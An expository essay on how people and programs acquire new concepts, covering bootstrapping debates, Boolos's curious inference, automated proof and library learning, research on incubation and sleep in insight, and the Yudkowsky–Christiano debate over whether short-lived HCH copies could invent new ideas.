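2. They connect "one" with single things and all the other words with more than one. At about 30 months, a child asked for one fish hands over one, but a child asked for any other number just hands over several.
3. They learn which words go with sets of two, three and four things, which they can recognize at a glance.
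4. They notice that the next word in the list goes with one more thing, and extend this to the rest of the list.

The words in the list begin as placeholders. Children learn how they relate to one another before learning what they mean. Adults can learn this way too. According to *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, statistics students can probably learn that "alpha" goes up as the "critical value" goes down before they understand either term.

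The philosopher Georges Rey objected that this explanation is circular. What a child knows about the first four number words fits many rules: the fifth word could mean five, or the meanings could start again, so that "five" means one and "six" means two. To settle on "each word means one more than the last", the child has to be able to think of that rule, and Fodor would say that she already had the concept if she could. Rey distinguishes possessing a concept from being able to use it now. In his view, bootstrapping might explain how children come to use number concepts, but not how they come to possess them.

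Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, replies that this sense of possession is empty. If people possess every concept they could eventually use, then even Fodor's strongest opponents would agree that people possess them all from birth. She thinks the only expressive power worth discussing is that of the concepts people can use now, which clearly grows.

Rey has a good point about the last step, because Carey does not specify which analogies between words and sets a child can consider. But Carey's sense of a new concept is the one that matters for philosophical progress, because Plato could not think with a concept that he could have acquired only through some unknown process of development. Her account also suggests that bootstrapping a new concept requires external symbols, such as words or mathematical notation. Children get these symbols from adults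 who can already count. Carey also finds large conceptual changes in the history of science, such as those in ideas about heat and electromagnetism. Nobody could teach the new meanings in those cases, so the pioneers would have had to supply both the placeholders and the meanings.

### Universal systems

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor differently. They argue that learning probably cannot add to people's expressive power because people have none left to gain.

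Their argument starts from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. Much simpler systems can do the same. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares, with eight rules that set each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. One rule, for example, turns a black square white if both its neighbours are black. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. People can learn to use such systems and reason about how they behave, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are universal too. If concepts are computations, people can already express all of them.

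This argument makes two large assumptions, the Church–Turing thesis and the claim that the mind is a computation, which a dualist might reject. A clerk could also update rows of squares correctly without understanding what they compute. Rule and Piantadosi say that minds can do more than follow rules and can use any computation as part of their own thinking, but the evidence for this is weaker. If they are right, though, Fodor's conclusion about expressive power is true but does little harm, because the range that learning leaves unchanged already includes everything.

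Learned concepts matter because people have limited time and memory. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot think a thought that takes six. But if it gives one name to the first three symbols and another to the last three, the thought takes only two. Psychologists call this chunking. Fodor knew that such shortcuts help, but he thought practical limits were theoretically uninteresting and based his argument on minds without such limits.

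Rule and Piantadosi also propose that people possess concepts to different degrees. They measure this in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a concept takes *T* bits to specify completely, and a learner needs *R* bits from her environment to arrive at it, she already has *T* − *R* of those bits. They illustrate this with word processors that can all display the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits.

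| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share the program already has |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | About 587,000 | Almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences, unlabelled | About 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters, unlabelled | About 57 | More than 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | Almost none | Almost all |

(For the sentences, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but they used natural logarithms there, and the table converts the figure to bits.)

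All four programs have the same expressive power, since anyone can type any text into any of them. They are therefore equal by Fodor's argument, but not equally useful to someone who wants *The Hobbit*. With enough time, someone who does not know the order of the chapters could try every order. At one per second, this would take nearly four billion years, and she would still have to recognize the right order when she reached it. Replacing missing information with time therefore takes an enormous amount of it, and works only for someone who can check her guesses.

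Old concepts can also make a new one harder to learn. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people are biased towards Newton's picture of space and time, so they may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to state it. They call such a concept "anti-possessed". They have not measured this for any real concept, but it would explain how a framework can make some ideas harder to learn without making any inexpressible.

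### Boolos's curious inference

*A Curious Inference* (1987), by the logician George Boolos, gives an extreme example of how useful one concept can be. The example depends on the difference between first-order and second-order logic. First-order logic allows statements about all or some things, such as "every whale is a mammal". Second-order logic also allows statements about all or some properties of things, such as the principle in Kripke's argument that whatever is true of Hesperus is true of Phosphorus.

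Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out Boolos's premises. They are easier to follow with a row of numbered dominoes, where *D*(*x*) means that domino *x* falls:

1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2 for every *n*.
2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2.
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*)).
4. *D*(1): the first domino falls.
5. If *D*(*x*), then *D*(*x* + 1): each domino that falls knocks over the next.

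The conclusion is *D*(*f*(5, 5)), that domino number *f*(5, 5) falls. It obviously does, since they all do. But the first three premises define a function that grows extraordinarily fast:

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A tower of 65,536 twos |

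The first row doubles *x*, and the second raises 2 to the power *x*. The third is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos is 65,536. A tower of five has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The last entry in the table is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger.

The obvious first-order proof goes from each domino to the next until it reaches *f*(5, 5). Boolos estimated that even with lemmas, intermediate results that a proof can reuse, any proof in a standard first-order system would need at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. That number is the tower of 65,536 twos, far more symbols than anyone could write down.

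A second-order proof fits in a few pages even when fully written out. The main idea is a definition that Ketland singles out. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains *x*, also contains *x* + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. N contains 1, and whenever it contains *x* it contains *x* + 1. So it contains 5.
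2. If *x* is in N, so is *f*(1, *x*), because the first row of the table starts at 2 and goes up by 2.
3. If every row up to some row *n* stays inside N, so does the next one, because premise 3 gets each new value by applying row *n* to the value before. So every row whose number is in N stays inside N, and *f*(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, the dominoes that fall form an inductive set. Everything in N belongs to every inductive set, so domino *f*(5, 5) falls.

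The proof does not involve calculating how large *f*(5, 5) is, but it assumes a comprehension principle, under which any condition that can be stated defines a set. First-order logic cannot express "belongs to every inductive set" without extra axioms about sets. Ketland (2022) wrote out the second-order proof in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step.

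Kurt Gödel had stated the general result in 1936. Arithmetic can be formalized in first-order logic, second-order logic and so on upwards. For any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements can be proved at both of two neighbouring levels but require a proof longer than *g*(*l*) at the lower level, where *l* is the length of the statement's shortest proof at the higher one. Moving up a level also makes some new statements provable, but Gödel emphasized that it can shorten existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

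In a more ordinary example from Ketland, 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, so at least two of them share a house. Anyone who can compare the sizes of two sets can prove this in a few lines. A first-order proof that avoids numbers and sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, because it has to handle the people and houses individually.

A reasoner with no limits could prove Boolos's conclusion without the concept of an inductive set, by counting to *f*(5, 5). Anyone with too little time for that needs the concept to get a proof. The same may be true of some philosophical questions. People might be able to express the answer, and arguments that lead to it might exist, but people might lack a concept that would make any of those arguments short enough to find.

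Boolos's example does not show that such concepts are hard to find by reflection. Most people see immediately that the domino must fall, which Boolos took as evidence that they do not reason in standard first-order logic. They seem to grasp the idea of "and so on" well enough. Mathematicians had argued this way for centuries before Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind defined the idea exactly in the late nineteenth century. As with Turing's clerk, the definition came from thinking about something familiar, and new logic was available to state it.

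### Who supplies the definition

Computer programs that search for proofs make it possible to separate finding a concept from using it. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) describes tests of several such programs on Boolos's problem, using higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. People had to supply suitable definitions, and the programs then found the necessary lemmas and a short proof.

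Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that giving the provers one definition, that of an inductive property, is enough for them to finish in milliseconds. They explain that provers of this kind generally do not introduce the necessary sets or properties themselves. Most avoid inventing lemmas, since any statement could be a lemma and the search would become unmanageable.

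The difficulty therefore comes partly from how engineers built these programs. Language models work differently, and Benzmüller and colleagues mention using them to draft formal versions of informal statements. Still, in this experiment the provers could have searched for ever if a person hadn't supplied a definition about a line long, after which they finished the rest of the proof in almost no time.

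### Programs that build their own concepts

Some programs invent definitions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, started with a few basic operations and used them to write short programs that solved a set of problems. It then looked for pieces of code that appeared in several solutions, named them and added them to a library for later use. It also trained on problems it had generated, to improve its predictions of which pieces to try.

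In one test, DreamCoder built a function to find the largest number in a list, used it to build another that finds the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by finding the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Written in the original operations, the sorting program was so long that finding it by trying every possibility would have taken vastly longer than the age of the universe. With the library of functions it had built, DreamCoder found it in minutes. Rule and Piantadosi cite this work as evidence that chunking can give a limited reasoner concepts it could not otherwise have reached.

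DreamCoder extracts concepts from problems it has already solved. This works well when easier problems resemble the harder ones and can be solved without the concept. The method would have helped Tartaglia less with the problem of points, since he had no agreed solutions from which to extract the idea of expectation. People also chose DreamCoder's problems and basic operations, which made useful concepts easier to find.

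Later systems use language models to write the programs. In 2025 Eric Pang built one that keeps a growing library while it solves ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It solved 26 percent of them, compared with about 16 percent for the same language model on its own. But it also made repeated attempts and learned from its errors, so the library may not explain all of the improvement. A program can also accumulate a large library without gaining any useful concepts. The same year, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover, which was supposed to prove theorems by collecting and reusing lemmas. They found no evidence that it reused them directly, and its advantage disappeared once they accounted for its extra computation.

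People also reuse earlier ideas, and this can mislead them. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes a model in which learners save parts of earlier solutions and build on them. In four experiments with 570 people, those who saw the same evidence in different orders arrived at systematically different concepts, as the model predicted. A thinker who forms an unhelpful concept early may therefore keep building on it, even with more time to think.

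### An algorithm for conceptual schemes

Fodor, Carey and DreamCoder's designers mostly consider one concept at a time. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Ruthenis asks how people find a whole conceptual scheme, such as the atoms, molecules and reactions of chemistry. He thinks that philosophical reasoning consists of finding such schemes, and that an algorithm for finding them would let people automate philosophy.

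For Ruthenis, a good scheme divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. He makes this more exact using work by John Wentworth on natural abstractions. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let *H* be a short high-level description. Then *H* is a good description if, once someone knows it, the other details tell her almost nothing more about any one of them:

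*P*(*L*ᵢ | *H*, all the other details) ≈ *P*(*L*ᵢ | *H*).

Someone studying a spinning gear can measure how fast one tooth moves and learn a lot about the other teeth. But if she already knows the gear's speed of rotation, the measurement adds almost nothing, so the speed of rotation belongs in *H*. The same description should work for other gears. Ruthenis thinks the phlogiston theory failed this test, because chemists had to give phlogiston positive weight to explain some experiments and negative weight to explain others.

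Ruthenis separates finding *H* from using it. An engineer who works out how a fault would affect a reactor may have a very hard problem, but she already knows which concepts to use. Ruthenis suggests that people find new concepts by generating candidates more or less at random and discarding those that fail. Since this would be far too slow on its own, he infers that they must also have ways to narrow the search, but he does not know what these are. He also has no settled way to choose which details to start with. He offers a test for a conceptual scheme and a rough description of the search, but not an algorithm.

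Ruthenis also argues that such discoveries often depend on a few particular people, and gives Claude Shannon's theory of information as a plausible example. The concept of computation is a counterexample, since Church, Turing and Post arrived at it independently.

Ruthenis also thinks people need many concrete examples before they can find a good scheme, because they have to see what the examples have in common. People who only reflect have very few examples of chemical reactions but plenty of moral judgments, and he thinks they could look for general values behind those judgments in much the same way. They would first have to decide which judgments to include. He accepts that this choice is partly a question about what people ought to value, and his formula does not answer it.

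## Sleep, breaks and the timing of insight

Ruthenis could not explain how people narrow their search for a new concept. People who make discoveries often report that the idea came when they had stopped searching. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that he saw a link between his work and non-Euclidean geometry as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his thoughts just before had seemed to lead to it. If new ideas depend on such breaks, hours of work are a poor measure of thinking time, because a thousand people who each think for an hour don't get the breaks that one person gets by spreading a thousand hours over a year.

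### How people get stuck

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling. The strings were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The room contained various objects, including pliers. The cleverest solution is to tie the pliers to one string, set it swinging, then hold the other string and catch the pliers as they come near.

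People usually think of pliers as a tool for gripping, and of this problem as one of reaching further. They try solutions based on these ideas, fail and get stuck. Once they see the pliers as a weight and the string as a pendulum, the answer is obvious. Psychologists use the term insight for cases like this, in which a person represents a problem wrongly, gets stuck, then changes the representation and suddenly sees the solution. Fixation is the tendency to stick to a familiar method or use of an object when it gets in the way of a better one.

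### Setting a problem aside

Incubation is a break from a problem after which people solve it more easily. In the usual experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else for a while and then returns to it, while another works for the same total time without a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of such experiments and found that breaks helped. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reports that their analysis covered 117 studies and the average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a break did better than about 61 percent of those who had none.

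Breaks helped most on tasks with many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. People gained more from a break if they had worked longer beforehand, and less if they spent it on something demanding. For word puzzles that require insight, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, asked 72 physicists and 113 professional writers to describe their most important creative idea of the day each evening for one or two weeks. About 20 percent of the ideas had come while the person was neither working nor thinking about the topic. In the first of two studies, the share was 26 percent for stalled problems and 14 percent for problems that were going well. In the second, it was 20 and 9 percent. Participants rated ideas that came at such times as highly as the others, both at the time and three or six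 months later.

The diaries don't show that breaks caused the ideas. People spend much of the day away from work, and they may misremember when an idea came to them. Four out of five ideas came while people were working or had the topic in mind. Ideas that felt like a sudden "aha" were rated higher than others at first, but their ratings fell further by the follow-up.

### Sleeping on it

The best-known evidence that sleep helps comes from a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut. Each row consists of the digits 1, 4 and 9. Participants compare the first two digits in a row. If they match, the result is the same digit, and if they differ, it is the remaining one of the three. Participants then compare this result with the next digit and continue to the end of the row, where the last result is the answer.

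```
Row:      1  1  4  4  9  4  9  4
Results:     1  9  1  4  4  1  9
```

The experimenters choose the rows so that the second result always equals the final one, which here is 9. Anyone who notices can stop after two steps instead of seven.

In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people on this puzzle and tested them either immediately or eight hours later. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Sleep after training improved insight*, shows that the eight hours helped people who slept but not those who stayed awake, by day or by night. Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013) report in *Insights into sleep's role for insight* that about 20 percent of people normally find the shortcut, and that a night's sleep tripled that share.

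Later researchers asked whether a nap would be enough, and which stage of sleep matters. Stage N1 is the lightest sleep and N2 is the next deepest. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave the number puzzle to 103 people and excluded the 16 who found the shortcut early. The others reclined in a dark room for 20 minutes, each holding a bottle that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*, used the same procedure with a different task. Participants learned which of two buttons to press for a cloud of moving dots, and partway through, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct button.

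| During the break, people | Found the shortcut: Lacaux and colleagues | Found the shortcut: Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed awake | 31% (15 of 49) | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Reached only N1 | 83% (20 of 24) | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Reached N2 | 14% (2 of 14) | 86% (24 of 28) |

The two studies had opposite results for N2. Löwe and colleagues had predicted in advance, based on the earlier study, that N1 would help and N2 would not. They found no support for either prediction and cannot say why. The tasks were different, and some of the groups were very small. In both studies, the groups depended on whether people fell asleep, so those who slept may have differed from the others to begin with.

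Random assignment avoids this last problem. In *Creativity and the Hypnagogic State*, Gomez, McClendon and Beeman (2026) assigned 65 people to watch a video or take a nap, and woke the nappers whenever they began to fall asleep. Both groups did about equally well on three creative tasks.

Sleep has also failed to help with classic insight problems. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, asked 77 people to work out how magic tricks were done and to solve three puzzles. One puzzle is to join nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines without lifting the pen, and most people keep their lines inside the square although nobody told them to. Neither three hours of sleep nor three hours awake made people more likely to find the solutions. In another experiment, with 62 people, much the same team found that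 a three-hour break helped with riddles but not with anagrams, and that sleeping during the break gave no further benefit. *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* reports that napping also didn't help with problems that have no single correct solution, the kind most like philosophical questions.

Some researchers have tried to steer sleepers back to a particular problem. Sanders and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, gave 57 people puzzles, each paired with its own sound. At night, they played the sounds for half of the unsolved puzzles. The next day, people solved 32 percent of those puzzles and 21 percent of the other unsolved ones. Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation*, found that sleep helped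 people solve a problem in a video game but that playing cues during sleep did not help further.

In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) played sounds to 20 people during REM sleep to prompt dreams about puzzles they had not solved. Most of the participants often realize that they are dreaming. The group later solved 42 percent of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17 percent of the others. But playing the sounds had no reliable effect on solving overall, so people may simply have dreamed about the puzzles that interested them most.

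Sleep may therefore help people notice a pattern in something they have practised many times. The evidence that it helps them represent a problem differently is much weaker.

### Why a break might help

Poincaré thought that his mind kept working on a problem without his knowledge. If so, a break should help even someone who has not started on the problem and so has no failed attempts to forget. Gilhooly's laboratory tested this by asking people for unusual uses of everyday objects. People who switched to another task immediately after hearing the instructions later did better than people whose break came in the middle, and both groups did better than people who had no break. Those who took breaks were probably not deliberately thinking about the objects during them, since they did the other task as well as people who had nothing else to think about.

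This is the best evidence for unconscious work, but listing uses for a brick does not require anyone to abandon a wrong way of seeing a problem. The claim that unconscious work also improves decisions is doubtful. Gilhooly cites an analysis of 92 studies in which people chose slightly better, on average, after a distraction. But Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage.

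Another explanation is that breaks help people forget a bad approach. In an experiment that Gilhooly describes, researchers gave people word problems with misleading clues. After a break, people were more likely to solve a problem if they had forgotten its clue, and they forgot more clues after longer breaks. Segal asked people to find the total area of an overlapping square and parallelogram, which is easy for anyone who sees the figure as two triangles that slide together into a rectangle. A break helped people who were stuck, but 4 minutes helped as much as 12, and doing a crossword helped as much as looking through a newspaper. Segal concluded that people only had to take their attention off the problem.

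A break also gives people a chance to come across something useful. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, list cues from the environment among the standard explanations, because a cue can remind people of something they knew but had failed to recall. Maier gave such a cue on purpose when people were stuck, by walking past and brushing against a string so that it swung. Many then found the pendulum solution within about a minute, and most of them did not seem to realize he had helped.

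The psychologist Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau argues that new ideas often come from handling things. One of his examples is a puzzle about putting 17 animals in four pens so that each pen holds an odd number. Four odd numbers always add up to an even number, so the pens have to overlap, with some animals counted more than once. In 2016 he and his colleagues had some people sketch on a tablet and others build pens and animals from craft materials. The builders were much more likely to find a solution. He thinks people sometimes see a problem differently only after rearranging the objects, whereas most theories of insight assume that the change in the mind comes first.

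### The case against unconscious thought

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater rejects unconscious work altogether. In *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* (2018), an extract from one of his books, he argues that a hard problem occupies most of the brain, whose networks are too interconnected to work on two such problems at once. Sudden insight also happens without any break. People can stare at a picture of black smudges for a minute, with no sense of getting closer, and then suddenly see a Dalmatian. They had no time away from the picture in which to solve it unconsciously.

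Chater and his colleagues Elizabeth Maylor and Greg Jones tested whether people can search their memory for one thing while thinking about another. They asked people to name foods, countries, or both. People who switched between the two did not produce answers much faster than people who named only one kind, as they should have if the mind could keep looking for countries while someone was naming foods. Chater thinks a break helps because people return to the problem without their earlier failed attempts in mind. He also points out that nobody who has failed to work out 17 × 17 suddenly thinks of 289 at a bus stop. Flashes of insight come only for problems that people can solve, or partly solve, in a single step.

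The memory experiment is good evidence against one kind of background search, but it involved familiar words and did not last for days. Chater also has trouble explaining why people did better after a break they took before starting, when they had no failed attempts to forget. He is more convincing about the stories of great discoveries. Poincaré described his experiences nearly 30 years after they happened. August Kekulé is said to have discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Gilhooly says the story is false, while Chater accepts it but says the dream gave Kekulé only a "flash of suspicion", which he then had to check.

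The explanations are compatible, and each may be right about some problems. For problems that require a new representation, forgetting has the most direct support. It also fits the nap studies better than unconscious work does. In the study by Lacaux and colleagues, people who found the shortcut did so an average of about 94 trials after the break. If they had solved the puzzle in their sleep, they should have known the answer when they woke. Löwe and colleagues suggest that sleep may instead have weakened what people had learned earlier, so that they returned to the task more as if they were new to it.

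### Working for a day without sleeping on it

Suppose a woman works on a problem for an hour or a day and then stops for good. A copy of her, with the memories she had at the start, takes over. What they lose compared with one person who takes breaks depends on why breaks help.

| If breaks help through | The woman, in one day | Her fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a bad approach | Can get this from a short walk | Has it at once, because she never tried the approach |
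| Slow unconscious work | Gets a few hours of it, but no nights | Starts again from nothing |
| Outside cues and objects | Gets only what is around her | Gets nothing new unless her surroundings differ |

If breaks help because people forget, a fresh copy is better than a break, since the copy has nothing to forget. But this applies only to fixation that comes from working on the problem. The people in Maier's experiment already thought of pliers as a tool for gripping when they entered the room, and a copy of any of them would have thought so too. The woman can also pass on her fixation in her notes, which could mislead her copy as the clues misled people in the word problems. These points apply to HCH, in which every node starts fresh but has the same habits of thought and depends on another node's wording of the question.

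If slow unconscious work is the cause, replacing the woman every day loses whatever she is not yet aware of and cannot write down. The finding that longer preparation makes a break more useful fits both explanations, because people who have worked for longer have more material for unconscious work and also more bad ideas to forget.

If outside cues are the cause, more time or more copies will help only if something new reaches them. One remedy is to give the woman materials to build with or a source of random words and pictures.

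### From puzzles to concepts

Laboratory puzzles take minutes to solve, but people took centuries to define probability and computation. Everyone in Maier's experiment knew what a pendulum was and only had to see that it was relevant. The experimenters knew a solution existed, and participants recognized it when they saw it. Someone forming a new concept may have none of these advantages, and may need years to find out whether the concept is any good.

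Even famous moments of insight may have been less sudden than they sound. Charles Darwin wrote in 1876 that the idea of natural selection had struck him when he read Thomas Malthus on population in 1838. The psychologist Howard Gruber and his co-author Paul Barrett looked at Darwin's notebook from that time. Darwin often used exclamation marks when excited, but the crucial passage has none, and the next day he wrote at length about the behaviour of primates.

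The puzzles are more relevant to the obstacles that keep people from a new concept. Tartaglia's attempts at the problem of points look like fixation, because he kept asking how much a player deserved for being ahead. But if a night's sleep or a fresh mind could cure that kind of fixation, mathematicians would have agreed on a solution long before 1654. Pacioli's textbook had presented the problem 160 years earlier, and each newcomer started without his predecessors' failed attempts in mind. However, newcomers who learned the problem from earlier books also learned to treat it as a question about rewarding the leader.

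## Whether short-lived copies of one person could invent a concept

Like the mathematicians who took up the problem of points after Pacioli, a node in HCH has a fresh mind, but it has perhaps one day to work rather than a whole career. In *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, asked how a system of such nodes could arrive at an idea that takes a person longer than a day to understand.

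### Yudkowsky's challenge

Suppose Hugh is clever but knows only arithmetic. In a day he can get as far as algebra, but then his time is up and the next copy starts again from arithmetic. Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

To train a network, a computer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Calculus gives the slope, which is how much the error changes when a parameter changes slightly, and the curvature, which is how the slope changes. A table of the curvature, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters needs a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids computing the whole table by computing how the slope changes in one direction at a time. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no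 everyday comparison that would explain it. He thought nobody without calculus could understand the method well enough to use it in a design, let alone invent it, even though people can picture a second derivative, such as curvature, as acceleration.

Yudkowsky could see only one way for the copies to succeed. Each could follow simple rules for reading and writing symbols, like Turing's clerk, and together they could run a program far more intelligent than any of them. He compared their role to that of an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man could not use the rulebook to order the food he likes. In the same way, Hugh's good sense could not guide a program that no copy of him understands.

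The copies would also need to get the program from somewhere. If they had to write it themselves, writing a program that reasons much better than Hugh would be a greater achievement than the invention the program was supposed to explain.

Christiano considered nearly the same problem in 2016. He imagined copies of someone who has never encountered calculus trying to write a good textbook on general relativity, which he thought sounded hard. No copy would live long enough to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, yet they would still have to write individual sentences that explained it correctly.

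### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepted that HCH cannot do better than a person who thinks for as long as he likes. But he expected that people, even those with little time, would eventually "converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about whether people can decompose intellectual work. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions, then testing those predictions.

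Christiano has also argued that calculus is a poor example of something that cannot be divided, because mathematicians have reduced it to formal rules. Suppose the copies want the slope of *x*² at *x* = 3. One works out how much *x*² rises between 3 and 3.1, divides by 0.1 and gets 6.1. Another does the same for 3.01 and gets 6.01, and a third uses 3.001 and gets 6.001. A fourth reads the three answers and guesses that the slope is 6. None of them needs more than arithmetic. Christiano thinks intuition mostly helps mathematicians reach results faster than they would by following formal rules, and that HCH has enough time to follow the rules.

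This is a good argument about using calculus, but inventing it also required somebody to think of asking for the slope at a single point. The copies in the example received that question from outside. Similarly, a person had to supply the definition for Boolos's dominoes.

Christiano suggested that the copies could make creative leaps by generating candidate ideas and checking them. In principle HCH has enough copies for this, although even a 100-character definition written with an alphabet of 30 characters means checking about 10¹⁴⁸ strings. The copies could shorten the search by checking only ideas that Hugh might come up with, but that helps only if he would occasionally come up with the right one.

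In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a critic argued that some problems need at least a year of one competent scientist's reasoning, and that short-lived copies could supply it only by acting as "human transistors". Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, for a total of about 1,900 years, really could not match one scientist's year. He could imagine them failing at problems that require unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively, but he did not see why they would fail at the engineering project under discussion, uploading a human brain.

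That exception includes much of what matters for philosophical progress. The disagreement was also narrower than it sounded. In a related discussion, one critic thought a week might be long enough if a scientist could catch up on everyone else's work in a day or two, but half an hour would be far too short.

### Two obstacles for a short-lived node

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on HCH, gives a more exact account of how a short life limits thinking. He first observes that everybody thinks by decomposition. To multiply 12 by 17, most people work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, and later perhaps what she has been complaining about. A woman who thought for a hundred years would also decompose questions, so decomposition doesn't explain how she differs from a node with one hour.

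One difference Harth finds is that the long-lived thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, while the node has time for only a few rounds. Good questions usually come from earlier answers. A chess player who has studied several lines may notice that one enemy bishop causes most of her trouble, and only then ask how to deal with it. The node does get much better answers, because whole trees of copies work on its questions.

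The other difference is that a node has to put everything it learns into text. Even if its helpers work for a thousand hours in total, the node only reads their replies, so it cannot pick up a skill that comes from seeing many examples. It may also miss something important, because a copy that answers a narrow question does not know which of its findings matter to the larger one. Harth recalls that a central idea of his own essays began as a footnote.

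*Can HCH Epistemically Dominate Ramanujan?* raises a harder case of the same problem. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for results that seemed to come to him in flashes. Later mathematicians verified most of them step by step, but this doesn't show that explicit steps could have produced the intuitions behind them. If they could not, HCH might be able to check results like Ramanujan's but not come up with them.

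One reader replied that people exaggerate the flashes. Ramanujan once solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1, in which the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. If the street has *n* houses and the house is number *x*, then *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which can be rewritten as

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions, a subject Ramanujan had worked on for years. He had also written in a notebook that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), years before he seemed to notice it on the spot. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan worked out every step.

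The reply makes Ramanujan's reasoning look easier to decompose. It is less encouraging about nodes, because the same reader attributes this kind of speed to hundreds or thousands of hours of work in one area of mathematics. A node would start with that experience only if Hugh already had it.

### A model of growing understanding

Harth puts the first obstacle into a simple model. Suppose each answer increases a thinker's understanding of a problem by a fixed fraction *c* of what she already understands. If she starts at 1, then after *t* questions her understanding is

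(1 + *c*)^*t*.

A node has time for 20 questions, and if each increases its understanding by 10 percent, its understanding grows by a factor of about 7. The long-lived thinker answers her own questions and spends only seconds on each, so suppose each increases her understanding by a thousandth as much, or 0.01 percent.

| Thinker | Gain per question | Questions | Understanding multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
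| Node | 10% | 20 | 6.7 |
| Long-lived thinker | 0.01% | 20,000 | 7.4 |
| Long-lived thinker | 0.01% | 100,000 | 22,000 |
| Long-lived thinker | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | About *e*¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³ |

She overtakes the node after about 19,000 questions, which takes 53 hours at one question every ten seconds. The figure of a thousandth is invented, but the result does not depend much on it. If she gained only a millionth as much as the node from each question, she would overtake it about six years into her hundred years of continuous thinking.

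The model also implies a limit on how hard a problem HCH can solve. Nodes can answer easy questions alone, slightly harder ones using good answers to easy ones, and so on. But at some level of difficulty, a node runs out of time before it understands the problem, even if every answer it receives is perfect. Nodes above it then cannot rely on answers to problems that hard. Harth concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent unless it searched by brute force.

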